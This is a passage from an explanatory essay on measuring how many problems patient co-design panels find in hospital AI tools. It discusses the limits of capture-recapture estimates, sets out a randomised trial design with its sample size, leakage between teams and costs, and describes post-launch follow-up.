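The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 60, but the tool has only 40 problems. The reviews missed 12 of them, not the 32 that the estimate implies. The overlap is small because the two groups looked in different places, and a small overlap raises the formula's estimate of how many problems remain.

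Estimating each kind separately solves the problem in this example, since 10 × 5 / 2.5 and 2 × 15 / 1.5 both equal 20. In practice, the numbers would be too small to rely on. Even in the combined calculation, the estimate falls from 60 to 48 if the person matching the lists counts five shared problems instead of four, and rises to 80 if they count three.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The overlap increases when some problems are obvious to any reviewer, or when one group reads the other's list. If the tool had another 30 problems that neither group could notice, such as a poor connection in a village nobody had visited, the figures would stay the same.

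A hospital shouldn't publish "32 undiscovered problems" on this basis. A small overlap is a reason to look further, perhaps by asking a third group that has seen neither list. The eight problems that only the panel found are more informative about co-design, provided someone has confirmed them and judged their severity.

### A trial that could settle it

A log shows what one technical team missed, but another team with more time or an extra nurse might have found the same eight problems. To separate the effect of patients from the effect of extra effort, researchers would need a randomised trial. Unlike the PreA comparison, it would include a group that worked without patients. It could work like this:

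1. Two teams, each with a clinician, a data scientist and a manager, review the same tool separately. A coin toss decides which one works with a patient panel.
2. The other team gets the same extra money and hours, and can spend them on anything except contact with patients or caregivers.
3. Both teams receive the same documents and deadline, and record problems in the same kind of log.
4. An editor rewrites all the entries in one style and mixes them together.
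5. Judges who don't know which team found a problem rate how serious it would be. They should include patients and caregivers as well as clinicians and engineers, because these groups may disagree about which harms are worst.
6. Investigators who also don't know its origin check whether each serious problem is real.

The main result would be the number of real, serious problems that each team found per tool. The researchers should commit to this measure before starting, and also report how many unfounded concerns each team raised. The judges will be able to tell where some entries came from despite the editing, since a problem about sharing a bed with a sick relative probably came from a caregiver. Asking the judges to guess the source of each entry would show how well the concealment worked.

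#### How many tools

Because both teams review the same tool, the trial compares them tool by tool. The number of tools required is roughly:

n = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, and *s* is the standard deviation, across tools, of the difference between the two teams' counts. The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 from the audit calculation, so it again gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. Suppose teams find an average of five serious problems without a panel and seven with one, and *s* is 3.5. The trial needs about 25 tools, or 50 reviews. If the panel adds only one problem per tool, the trial needs about 100 tools.

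A single hospital working at Stanford's 2024 rate of one assessment a month would need over two years to review 25 tools once each. Five hospitals could take five tools each. A small pilot should come first, because the value of *s* is unknown.

#### Leakage between teams

A reviewer who has worked with a patient panel may remember the patients' questions and ask about lost cancellations when she later reviews another tool without a panel. This is good for the hospital but makes the panel look less useful than it was. If it led teams without panels to find one of the two extra problems that panels find, the difference would fall from two to one, and the trial would need four times as many tools to detect it.

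Keeping each team permanently with or without a panel prevents this, but with only ten teams, one brilliant reviewer could affect the results for five tools. The cleanest solution is to use 50 teams for one review each and draw the two teams for each tool from different hospitals. The supplier can also carry ideas from one team to the other, so it should answer questions in writing through the trial's organisers.

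#### What it would cost

Suppose each review takes three people four days at £400 a day. Fifty reviews would cost £240,000. A panel of six, paid £35 an hour for six hours, would add £1,260 per review, or £31,500 for 25 reviews, and the other teams would get the same amount. If the teams report 750 problems and three judges spend five minutes on each at £50 an hour, the judging would add about £9,400. The total would be about £312,000, excluding the cost of checking the problems and following up the tools.

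That is a lot for one hospital but modest for a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research cost about £1.3 million on average. The hospitals would have to review many of these tools anyway. Adding a third set of teams that could interview a few patients but had no panel would require another 25 reviews and show whether co-design finds more than ordinary consultation.

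#### Following the tools after launch

For a year after each launch, the researchers should collect complaints, reported errors and the results of subgroup audits. They can then check whether either team had predicted each problem. This would reveal some problems that both teams missed, without relying on the assumptions behind capture-recapture.

When participants predict a serious problem, the hospital can't ethically leave it unfixed to test whether they were right, so the follow-up may not show the most useful predictions. The researchers therefore need to count problems that the hospital fixed before launch separately from those that appeared later.

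This trial still couldn't show whether panels leave patients better off, because each hospital would launch one version of the tool, with fixes suggested by both teams. To find out, researchers would have to randomise whole hospitals to review a tool either with or without a panel before launching it. For the no-show predictor, they could compare how many patients in each group of hospitals got the care they needed, and how long they waited for it. Hospitals differ in many other ways, so this would take dozens of them and cost far more.
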